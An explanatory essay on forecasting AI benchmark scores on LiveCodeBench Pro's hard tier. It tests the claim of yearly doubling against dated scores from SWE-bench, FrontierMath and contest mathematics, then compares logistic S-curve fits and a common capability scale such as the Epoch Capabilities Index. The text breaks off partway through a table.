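# Forecasting AI scores on algorithmic-reasoning tests from doubling trends in mathematics and software engineering

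## The three kinds of test and what their scores measure

Researchers compare AI language models on benchmarks, which are fixed or regularly renewed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Forecasters use the scores of successive models to predict scores that nobody has measured yet. One such forecast is that the best AI scores on tests of algorithmic reasoning (devising a correct and fast procedure for a new problem) should double each year. It is based on the claim that the best scores on mathematics contests and on tests of repairing real software have roughly doubled each year.

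LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark built from programming contests. In late 2025 the four best models had each solved one of fifteen hard problems, or just under 7%, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a post about a survey of expert forecasts. If that score doubled every year, it would reach about 13% in late 2026, 27% in late 2027 and 53% in late 2028.

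The "best score" in such an argument is the highest result published for any model on a benchmark by a given date. A series of best scores therefore combines results from models built by different companies and tested by different people, often under different conditions.

### Contest mathematics

The MATH benchmark is the usual starting point. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. In one problem, the solver must work out how many different pairs Tom can pick from six marbles, of which three are yellow and look the same, and the others are red, green and blue. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours.

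A model receives the problem as text and writes a reply, with or without working, that puts the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. A program then compares the boxed answer with the stored one. It ignores spaces, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and accepts an answer with or without its units, but otherwise the match must be exact. The working doesn't affect the score. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions on similar grounds how far mathematics benchmarks test reasoning, since a model can reach a correct answer by memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut.

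Each MATH problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, an introductory American contest, are often at level 1, while questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are at level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues gave twenty of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved eight, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved eighteen, missing the other two because of arithmetic errors.

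Forecasters often cite the AIME as a benchmark by itself. Each exam has fifteen questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so scoring is trivial. But with so few questions, each one is worth almost seven percentage points of an exam's score.

FrontierMath tests research-level mathematics, unlike the competition mathematics of MATH and the AIME, though arguments about AI progress often cite the three together. The research institute Epoch AI introduced it in late 2024, with hundreds of original problems in fields such as algebraic geometry, number theory and category theory. More than 70 mathematicians took part, and *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the problems as far beyond the standard competition or textbook level. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists the tests behind the institute's index of AI capabilities, has one entry for level 5 of MATH, another for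 a set of mock AIME papers, and others for FrontierMath.

FrontierMath's top tier, Tier 4, originally consisted of 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that its system for assisting mathematicians solved 23 of 48 problems, excluding two public samples, a record at the time. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the final answers themselves. As with the marble problem, the score depends on the final answer, but reaching that answer takes far more work. A trend that combines MATH and FrontierMath scores therefore doesn't measure the same thing throughout.

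### Repairing real software

Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family take their problems from GitHub, a website where many programmers store and discuss their code. Users post "issues" to report bugs or request features, and programmers respond with "pull requests", which propose changes to the code. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and that made at least one failing test pass.

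In a typical problem, the model receives an issue of about 195 words and a snapshot of the whole project, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. It must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to add, remove or change. The programmers' own fixes were only about 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit.

A script then applies the patch and runs the tests. The tests that used to fail must now pass, which shows that the patch fixes the issue. Other tests, a median of 51 per problem, check that the patch has broken nothing else. If any test fails, the issue counts as unresolved. The score is the percentage of issues resolved.

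Few models in 2023 could read more than a fraction of such a project at once, so someone had to choose which files to show them. That choice is part of the harness, which is the software, tools and limits within which a model runs on a benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues tripled the score of Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, on the same issues by changing only the text it was shown. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a keyword search picked the files, and 4.8% when it was given the files that the programmers had edited. It resolved 5.9% when the researchers also cut nearly everything in those files except the edited passages.

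A more recent example is the AI co-mathematician's score of 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which measures a model and its harness together. The developers used their own tools and set no limit on the number of model calls or the amount of text generated, which they name as an important difference from earlier evaluations.

SWE-bench also has several versions, and their scores are not directly comparable. Jimenez and colleagues selected 300 issues that were more self-contained for a "Lite" version. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% on Lite and 1.31% on the full set, so the change of problems alone roughly doubled its score.

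OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later produced SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 issues. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), they did so because some of the original tests were too specific, some issue descriptions were vague, and some projects were hard to set up. SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, is a separate and harder collection of 1,865 problems, divided into public, commercial and held-out parts. The *LiveCodeBench* page on Codesota, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at about 23% on Pro and above 70% on Verified. Codesota is a secondary source, but the gap is too large to come from rounding. A model's SWE-bench score is hard to interpret without knowing the version and the harness.

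### Contest programming

The forecast centres on the algorithmic-reasoning test LiveCodeBench Pro. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues assembled its first 584 problems, all from before 25 April 2025 (*LiveCodeBench Pro*, 2025). Many come from Codeforces, a website that holds frequent programming contests and rates every participant. Others come from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils and the regional and national rounds that lead up to it. The rest come from a few university contests. The team collects problems as they appear in live contests, before anyone has posted a solution, to reduce contamination (the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data).

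Zheng and colleagues illustrate one type of contest problem with a Codeforces puzzle called Colouring Game. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. On her turn, Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same with blue. Whoever cannot move loses. The program has one second to work out who wins if both play perfectly, on a row that may have 500,000 cells.

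The player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the counts are equal, the outcome depends on the lengths of the stretches in which red and blue alternate. A standard theorem assigns a value to each length, but computing each value from the earlier ones takes steps that grow with the square of the length, reaching hundreds of billions for the longest rows. A contestant who prints the values for short stretches can notice that they repeat every 34 places from length 100 onwards. The program then needs only the first few values and fits into about twenty lines. Without that observation, a contestant can write a correct program that runs far too slowly.

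A model receives the statement of a problem like this, including the time and memory limits, and is told to write a solution in C++. According to Inspect Evals' *LiveCodeBench-Pro*, the documentation of an open-source version of the benchmark, the software then extracts the program from the model's reply and passes it to an automatic judge, which runs it against hidden test cases. The model gets credit only for the verdict "Accepted", which requires the program to pass every case within the time limit.

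Inspect Evals also lets users choose the problems by quarter, from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and by difficulty. The tiers follow the Codeforces scale, on which a contestant whose rating equals that of a problem has a 50% chance of solving it:

| Tier | Problem rating | Zheng and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 2000 | a world-class contestant needs about 15 minutes and textbook techniques |
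| Medium | above 2000, up to 3000 | the solver must combine established algorithms with non-trivial mathematical reasoning |
| Hard | above 3000 | more than 99.9% of participants fail, and sometimes everybody does |

Each quarter's problem set is small. Inspect Evals' trial runs covered 89 easy problems from the first quarter of 2025 and 56 medium ones from the second. On a set of fifteen hard problems, each problem is worth 6.7 points, so a model that goes from solving one problem to solving two has doubled its score.

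The benchmark has two scores. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt at each, and Zheng and colleagues give it for each tier. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the strongest model in their first table, reached 83.1% on easy problems, 53.5% on medium ones and 0.0% on hard ones. The other score is an Elo rating, named after the system that ranks chess players, which puts models on the same scale as human contestants. If the solver has rating r and the problem has rating d, the chance of success is

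1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

A solver has about a 9% chance of solving a problem rated 400 points above them, and about a 1% chance if it is rated 800 points above. Zheng and colleagues use this relationship to estimate a model's rating, r, from the problems it solved and failed. They choose the r that best explains those results, given each problem's rating and a prior guess about where ratings usually fall. They estimated 2116 for o4-mini-high, which places it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

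The rating depends heavily on the number of attempts. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini, at its medium setting, at 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with up to ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal, where the model could compile and test its programs before submitting them. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that these tools account for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points. Their own figures exclude tools, so a later score obtained with tools would not continue the same series.

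### A percentage is a share of a chosen set

Except for the Elo rating, each score is the percentage of problems solved from the set that the test's designers chose, not an amount of ability. Suppose, as a simplification, that one model solves every problem rated up to 2000 and none above, and that a later model solves everything up to 2400. Two tests of ten problems each could score them as follows.

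| | Rated up to 2000 | 2001 to 2400 | Above 2400 | First model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 problem | 1 problem | 8 problems | 10% | 20% |
| Test B | 6 problems | 1 problem | 3 problems | 60% | 70% |

The first model scores 10% on Test A and 60% on Test B. The improvement is the same in both rows, but the score doubles on Test A and grows by a sixth on Test B. If Test A had five problems in the middle band, its score would have risen from 10% to 60%, and if it had none there, its score would not have changed. The growth rate of a score therefore depends on how the test's problems happen to be spread across difficulty levels, as well as on the models.

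Zheng and colleagues found the same effect in their data. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that call for two pointers, a simple technique, and 37% of those that call for a segment tree, a more elaborate one. But the segment-tree problems were much harder, with a mean rating of 2629 against 1777. After correction for difficulty, the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

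Benchmark authors also have a reason to make new tests hard. Jimenez and colleagues write that tasks must be difficult enough to stump existing models, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Very low first scores are therefore partly a result of design, and low scores have the most room to double.

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates models. The original LiveCodeBench, an older and easier relative of LiveCodeBench Pro, is close to saturation. On 1 September 2026, the top seven models in Vals AI's public ranking, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), all scored between 88% and 91%. These scores cannot double, because doubling any score above 50% would take it past 100%.

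## The case for extending the doubling trend

The forecast of yearly doubling on LiveCodeBench Pro depends on two premises and an inference from them:

1. The best scores on mathematics tests and on repository-level coding tests such as SWE-bench have grown by a steady factor of about two each year.
2. The growth came from more computing power, better training methods and the efforts of AI companies. These causes affect every kind of reasoning test, and they continue.
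3. Therefore, the best score on an algorithmic-reasoning test should also double each year.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The 2026 figure is almost exactly double the 7% that models had reached when the survey began. But in its summary, the institute does not report that any expert relied on a doubling trend, and yearly doubling from 14% would pass 100% before 2030.

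Parts of the argument appear elsewhere. *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*, a personal web page, calls progress on SWE-bench exponential because the best score rose from 1.96% in November 2023 to 80.9% in November 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) extends a yearly doubling, but for self-driving ride-hailing rather than AI test scores, from 2.2% in 2027 to 17.3% in 2030.

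### Why forecasters extend trends

A forecaster can extend a trend without a theory of how AI models work, using only past scores and the assumption that whatever raised them will continue to do so. A forecaster who sets the trend aside has to judge which problems the next models will be able to solve, and such forecasts have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark and on two tests of knowledge and reading.

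Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, is a more direct example. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The best Cybench score was 35% at the time of the survey. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. After reading explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI suggested that the forecasts were too low because some respondents had pointed to the tasks' difficulty instead of extrapolating the trend, and some had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test. Doubling 35% would have given 70%, which is also too low but closer than the median.

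Individual forecasters report similar errors. In *Hurtling through 2026*, one writes that a full-year forecast about software tasks already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

Even forecasts that follow a trend have sometimes been too low. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to the time horizons of leading models released before the era of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) and compares it with eight later models. All eight were above the trend, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted, a lead of almost two doublings. The paper warns that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected this result.

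Some evidence also suggests that mathematics and coding scores share causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on both fields, and in both a program can easily check whether an answer is correct. This helps companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Answers in contest programming can also be checked this way.

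Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, gives reason for doubt because it showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. LiveCodeBench Pro's pass@1 score is even more restrictive, allowing one attempt and no tools. Two tests may therefore not improve together even if they cover the same subject and are both checked automatically.

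Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because many companies optimise their models for that benchmark. If they were right, SWE-bench Verified scores rose partly for a reason that may not apply to LiveCodeBench Pro.

### The best scores by date

Dated scores provide a check on the claim of steady yearly doubling. For contest mathematics, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* combines the AIME, mock AIME papers and the HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, tracks MathArena, which runs models on new contests soon after they take place. *DeepSeek V4*, a copy of a results table for a Chinese model and its rivals, has scores from the February 2026 HMMT.

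OpenAI supplied the first SWE-bench Verified score when it released that version in August 2024. The survey review by Epoch AI has the scores for late 2024 and for 2025, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, has later ones. For the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the record set by GPT-5 Pro. The latest Tier 4 score comes from the technology news outlet QbitAI, in its September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

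| Test | Date | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, Epoch AI's composite | April 2025 | 85% | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini |
| | July 2025 | 88% | Grok 4 |
| MathArena | November 2025 | about 83% | |
| | December 2025 | 97% | |
| HMMT, February 2026 contest | April 2026 | 97.7% | |
| SWE-bench, full set | late 2023 | 1.96% | Claude 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o |
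| | late 2024 | 55.0% | Amazon Q Developer Agent |
| | December 2024 | 71.7% | o3 |
| | November 2025 | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| | by August 2026 | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | about 23% | GPT-5 |
| | by August 2026 | 80.0% | Claude Fable 5 |
| FrontierMath, main set | late 2024 | 2.0% | |
| | December 2024 | 24% | o3 |
| | end of 2025 | 40.7% | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | October 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro |
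| | end of 2025 | 31.3% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| | 2026 | 48% | AI co-mathematician |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra |

Some neighbouring rows come from different problems or harnesses. The best scores in contest mathematics, 88% in July 2025 and 83% in November, come from different collections of contests, so the apparent fall may not be real. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI published in June 2026, while the earlier scores are on 48 problems from the original set. The SWE-bench Pro scores for 2026 are the companies' own.

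According to Stanford HAI, performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, which is well short of a doubling. These percentages are easy to misread as the share of issues resolved. In the same report, the best model resolved 76.8% of the issues in February 2026, in a comparison that ran every model with the same software.

### How long the doublings took

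If a score doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. A score that rises from s₁ to s₂ in t months therefore satisfies

s₂/s₁ = 2^(t/D).

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and solving for D gives the doubling time:

D = t × ln 2 / ln(s₂/s₁).

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% to 80.9% in 15 months, a growth factor of 2.44. The doubling time is therefore 15 × ln 2 / ln 2.44, or 11.7 months, which is roughly the yearly doubling the argument depends on.

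Other pairs of scores give very different doubling times. The last column of the next table shows what the LiveCodeBench Pro score would be after a year at each doubling time, starting from one hard problem solved out of fifteen (6.7%).

| Test and period | Scores | Months | Doubling time | 6.7% after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to November 2025 | 33.2% to 80.9% | 15 | 12 months | 14% |
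| SWE-bench Verified, August to December 2024 | 33.2% to 71.7% | 4 | 3.6 months | 67% |
| SWE-bench Verified, December 2024 to November 2025 | 71.7% to 80.9% | 11 | 63 months | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro, September 2025 to August 2026 | 23% to 80.0% | 11 | 6 months | 26% |
| FrontierMath, 2025, from the score before o3 | 2.0% to 40.7% | 12 | 2.8 months | over 100% |
| FrontierMath, 2025, from o3's score | 24% to 40.7% | 12 | 16 months | 11% |
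| FrontierMath Tier 4, October to December 2025 | 13% to 31.3% | 3 | 2.4 months | over 100% |
| Contest mathematics composite, April to July 2025 | 85% to 88% | 3 | 60 months | 7.7% |

Only one row gives a yearly doubling, and it averages two periods with very different growth rates. The SWE-bench Verified score went through 1.1 doublings in the four months to December 2024, but less than a fifth of a doubling in the following eleven months. Starting the calculation in December 2024 instead of August 2024 would have given a doubling time of more than five years.

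For FrontierMath, the doubling time depends on whether the forecaster counts one model, o3, in the starting score. Both possible starting scores date from late 2024, but including o3 lengthens the doubling time from about 3 months to 16.

The longer, two-year series in *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline* does not avoid the problem of choosing dates, because it begins with the full set of SWE-bench issues and ends with the Verified selection, so its first and last scores are not comparable. The scores rise from 1.96% to 80.9%, a factor of 41, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months. Yearly doubling from 1.96% would have reached only 7.8%.

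Annual doubling fits one stretch of SWE-bench Verified and none of the other series in the table. The data support the looser claim that scores on these tests have risen quickly, but that doesn't give a rate to extend. Depending on which pair of scores sets the rate, the same method forecasts a score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier after one year of anywhere from 7.6% to an impossible figure above 100%.

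### The ceiling

The best score on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% before the end of 2024, so it could no longer double. Extending the yearly doubling trend from the 80.9% of November 2025 would give 162% a year later. *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline* instead projects a curve that flattens as it approaches 100%, reaching 98% in mid-2027.

The actual score did not rise at first. *DeepSeek V4* listed four models in April 2026 that all scored between 80.2% and 80.8%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, only about a sixth higher than 80.9%. But over the same period, the share of issues the best model failed to resolve fell by almost three quarters, from 19.1% to 5.0%. When a score is already high, its growth factor is a poor measure of how much the models have improved.

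*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on combining many benchmarks into one scale, treats each benchmark's limited range of difficulty as an obstacle to long-run extrapolation. An S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, at least stays within a benchmark's maximum score.

### Task lengths that double

AI research does have a steadier doubling trend, but it is in the length of tasks that models can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR timed skilled people on software tasks and then tested models on the same tasks. The task length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and was around 110 minutes for o3. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found a doubling time of under three months on the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

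Task length has no ceiling at 100%, so it can keep doubling after a score has stopped rising. Converting it into a score requires knowing how long the test's tasks are. In a discussion under the 2025 forum post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, one participant tried to predict the best score at the end of that year on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. The best score at the time was 45%, and in a sample of 73 tasks, a task at the 45th percentile of length took about 27 actions. If the length that models could manage doubled every three months, they would handle tasks of about 100 actions by the end of the year, and roughly 80% of the tasks were no longer than that.

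The doubling trend gave a forecast of 80% on OSWorld, which the participant thought sounded high. The result was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's survey review, so the forecast was fairly good. A fourfold increase in task length, from 27 to 100 actions, raised the predicted score from 45% to 80% because of how many OSWorld tasks happened to fall in that range. LiveCodeBench Pro grades its problems by difficulty rating instead of length, so a forecaster would first need to work out how the two are related.

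### The reply from low scores

A defender of the doubling forecast can accept that high scores stop doubling and still apply the rule to LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The score there is 7%, which leaves room for three doublings. The defender needs the rule to hold only for the next year or two, when an S-curve may look much like steady doubling.

Scores on several tests that started low support this reply, and on two of them a forecast of doubling would have been too low. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on practical computing tasks, the best score rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026.

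The doubling trend also gave too low a forecast for FrontierMath Tier 4. Doubling the late-2025 score of 31.3% gives 63% for the end of 2026. Traders on the prediction market Manifold expected about the same. In a May 2026 copy of *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, they gave a 30% probability to the most likely range, 60–70%, and a 4% probability to a score of 90% or more. About four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, although on the corrected problems.

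These examples make a doubling within a year look plausible for a test with low scores. But scores on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench roughly quadrupled, so the examples don't show that two is the right factor. They may also overstate typical growth, because a review of progress is more likely to feature a test on which scores rose than one on which they stayed near zero.

A doubling trend for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier cannot start from the 0% that Zheng and colleagues reported in June 2025, because the formula divides by the starting score. It has to start from the later score of one problem in fifteen, which is very imprecise. If the fifteen problems were a random sample of hard problems, a model that solved one could have a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, at the 95% confidence level. If the best model solved two of fifteen a year later, the doubling time would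 be 12 months. If it solved three, the doubling time would be 7.6 months, and if it solved only one, there would be no growth.

Errors in the early years also affect every later forecast. The superforecaster who extended a yearly doubling for self-driving ride-hailing noted that one flat year would change his numbers dramatically. If the best score on the hard problems stayed at 7% for a year and then doubled annually, the forecast for late 2028 would be 27% instead of 53%.

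## The case for fitting an S-curve to a common capability scale

Another way to forecast a benchmark score is to extend the trend in models' capability, then work out what score that capability would earn. Capability means a number estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. It has no maximum, so it can keep rising at a steady rate while the benchmark score follows an S-curve that never passes 100%.

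Forecasters who hold this position can accept most of the case for doubling, including the premise that progress is fairly steady and carries over from one test to another. They disagree with supporters of doubling about which quantity grows steadily.

### Odds, logits and the logistic curve

If a model solves a share p of the problems on a test, its odds are

odds = p / (1 − p).

A model that solves 80% of the problems has odds of 4, because it solves four for each one it fails. The odds are 1 at a score of 50%, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. They have no upper limit, so they can keep growing by the same factor each year even when the score no longer can.

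The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

It is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. If the odds grow by a constant factor each year, the logit rises by a constant amount and forms a straight line over time. The logistic function, written σ, turns a logit back into a score:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the logit of a score starts at a and rises by r each year, the score after t years is σ(a + rt), where σ is the logistic function, so the score follows an S-curve. The Elo formula for contest programming is also a logistic curve, and a gain of 400 rating points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten.

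The score on a logistic S-curve rises at r × p × (1 − p) per year, where p is the score as a fraction and r is the growth rate when scores are very low. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the score grows almost exponentially. In the middle, p × (1 − p) hardly changes (0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.21 at 30% or 70%), so the curve is almost a straight line. Near the top, the rise is roughly proportional to the share of problems still unsolved, so the curve flattens.

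### Growing odds compared with doubling scores

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% to 80.9% in the 15 months to November 2025. The odds of solving a task therefore rose from 0.332/0.668 = 0.497 to 0.809/0.191 = 4.24, a factor of 8.52. The yearly factor is 8.52^(12/15), or about 5.55.

Suppose the odds on a new test grow at the same rate, and the best model starts by solving one problem in fifteen. Its odds are 1/14, or 0.071. A year later they are 0.071 × 5.55 = 0.397, which is a score of 0.397/1.397, or 28%.

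| Years from the start | Score doubles each year | Odds grow 5.55-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 13% | 28% |
| 2 | 27% | 69% |
| 3 | 53% | 92% |
| 4 | 107% (impossible) | 98.5% |

An S-curve gives a higher forecast than the doubling trend in each of the first three years, although it eventually flattens. The SWE-bench doubling trend comes from the middle of the curve, where the score grew only 2.4-fold while the odds grew 8.5-fold. At low scores, the odds and the score are nearly equal, so the same growth in odds more than quadruples the score.

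An S-curve looks exponential at low scores, but a growth factor measured between 33% and 81% does not apply at 7%. This weakens the argument that a doubling rule is safe there.

Extrapolating the odds nine months forward from a score of 80.9% gives 94% for August 2026, close to the actual best score of 95.0%. But the same curve gives about 90% for April 2026, when several leading models still scored just below 81%, so the close match in August may be partly luck.

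Fitting an S-curve still leaves the problem of choosing dates. The next table uses the same pairs of scores as the earlier table of doubling times. Its last two columns start from a score of one problem in fifteen and compare growth in the odds with growth in the score by a constant factor.

| Test and period | Yearly growth in odds | After a year, from growing odds | After a year, from a growing score |
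|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to November 2025 | 5.55-fold | 28% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified, August to December 2024 | 130-fold | 90% | 67% |
| SWE-bench Verified, December 2024 to November 2025 | 1.8-fold | 11% | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro, September 2025 to August 2026 | 17-fold | 55% | 26% |
| FrontierMath, 2025, from the score before o3 | 34-fold | 71% | over 100% |
| FrontierMath, 2025, from o3's score | 2.2-fold | 13% | 11% |
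| FrontierMath Tier 4, October to December 2025 | 86-fold | 86% | over 100% |
| Contest mathematics composite, April to July 2025 | 2.8-fold | 17% | 7.7% |

The forecasts that assume growing odds are all possible scores, but they range from 11% to 90%. Two scores from one benchmark are too few to determine the growth rate. A common capability scale is meant to give a better estimate by combining results from many benchmarks.

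### One scale from many benchmarks

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The model scores 50% when the two are equal and higher when C_m is greater than D_b.

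The slope, α_b, sets how quickly the score changes as capability rises, and it depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. As the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to capability, but only within a narrow range. A test with a wide mix of difficulties responds over a wider range, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

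Nobody can observe C, D or α directly. The researchers estimate all of them together from the scores, which is possible because many models have taken several of the same tests. Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 1 and that the first has a difficulty of 0. The estimates then follow in order:

1. Model A scores 50% on the first test, so its capability is 0.
2. Model B scores 73% on the first test. The logit of 73% is 1, so B's capability is 1.
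3. Model B scores 27% on the second test. The logit of 27% is −1, so the second test has a difficulty of 2.
4. Model C scores 50% on the second test, so its capability is 2.

Model C never took the first test, but the formula predicts that it would score σ(2), or 88%. This prediction is possible because Model B took both tests, so its scores can be used to place them on the same scale.

The real data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. No set of values reproduces every score exactly, so a program searches for the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

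Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit equally well. For example, the predictions stay the same if we add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. To choose one set, the researchers give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The fit does not use release dates. When the researchers later plotted capability against release date, the best models lay roughly on a straight line. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, and GPT-5 at its high setting 2.65.

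Extending this line by three years, at 0.55 units a year, gave a capability of around 4.4 for October 2028, a rise of about twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers translated this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is this wide even though the forecast assumes that the trend continues. They call the forecast naive because it leaves out the causes of progress. Slower growth in computing power could make it too high, and AI systems that speed up AI research could make it too low.

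A forecaster can predict scores on a single benchmark by putting the projected capability into the formula with the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The researchers suggest this especially for benchmarks with few results, as long as one number describes the models' abilities on that benchmark well enough. If it doesn't, they think extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may work better.

They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% instead of the S-curve. The two shapes fit almost equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. But the choice matters a great deal for a test with low scores. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 38 percentage points a year, and a straight line with that slope goes from 6.7% to 45% in the first year. The same two SWE-bench scores therefore lead to a forecast of 13% if the forecaster extends a yearly doubling, 28%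 with an S-curve, and 45% with a straight line.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same formula to new results and publishes the capability values as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the scale for the other models.

The units are therefore arbitrary, but according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Because the program fits all the data jointly, a model's value can change when scores for other models are added. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar statistical model to compare the quality of AI services for a price index, keeps certain benchmarks fixed as anchors so that recent benchmarks with few results don't distort the scale linking older and newer models.

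According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index's fit is now Bayesian, so it also produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. For example, Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

Slopes differ considerably between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, Epoch AI expects its score to go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

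The two scores in the worked example give a rough slope for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, with an ECI of 129, scored 33.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5, with an ECI of 150, scored 80.9%. The logit rose by 2.14 over 21 ECI points, a slope of about 0.10. The next table shows what each slope would mean after one year for a new test on which the best model now solves one problem in fifteen, if the best ECI keeps rising at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

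| Slope borrowed from | Slope | Yearly growth in odds | Score after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 3.1-fold | 18% |
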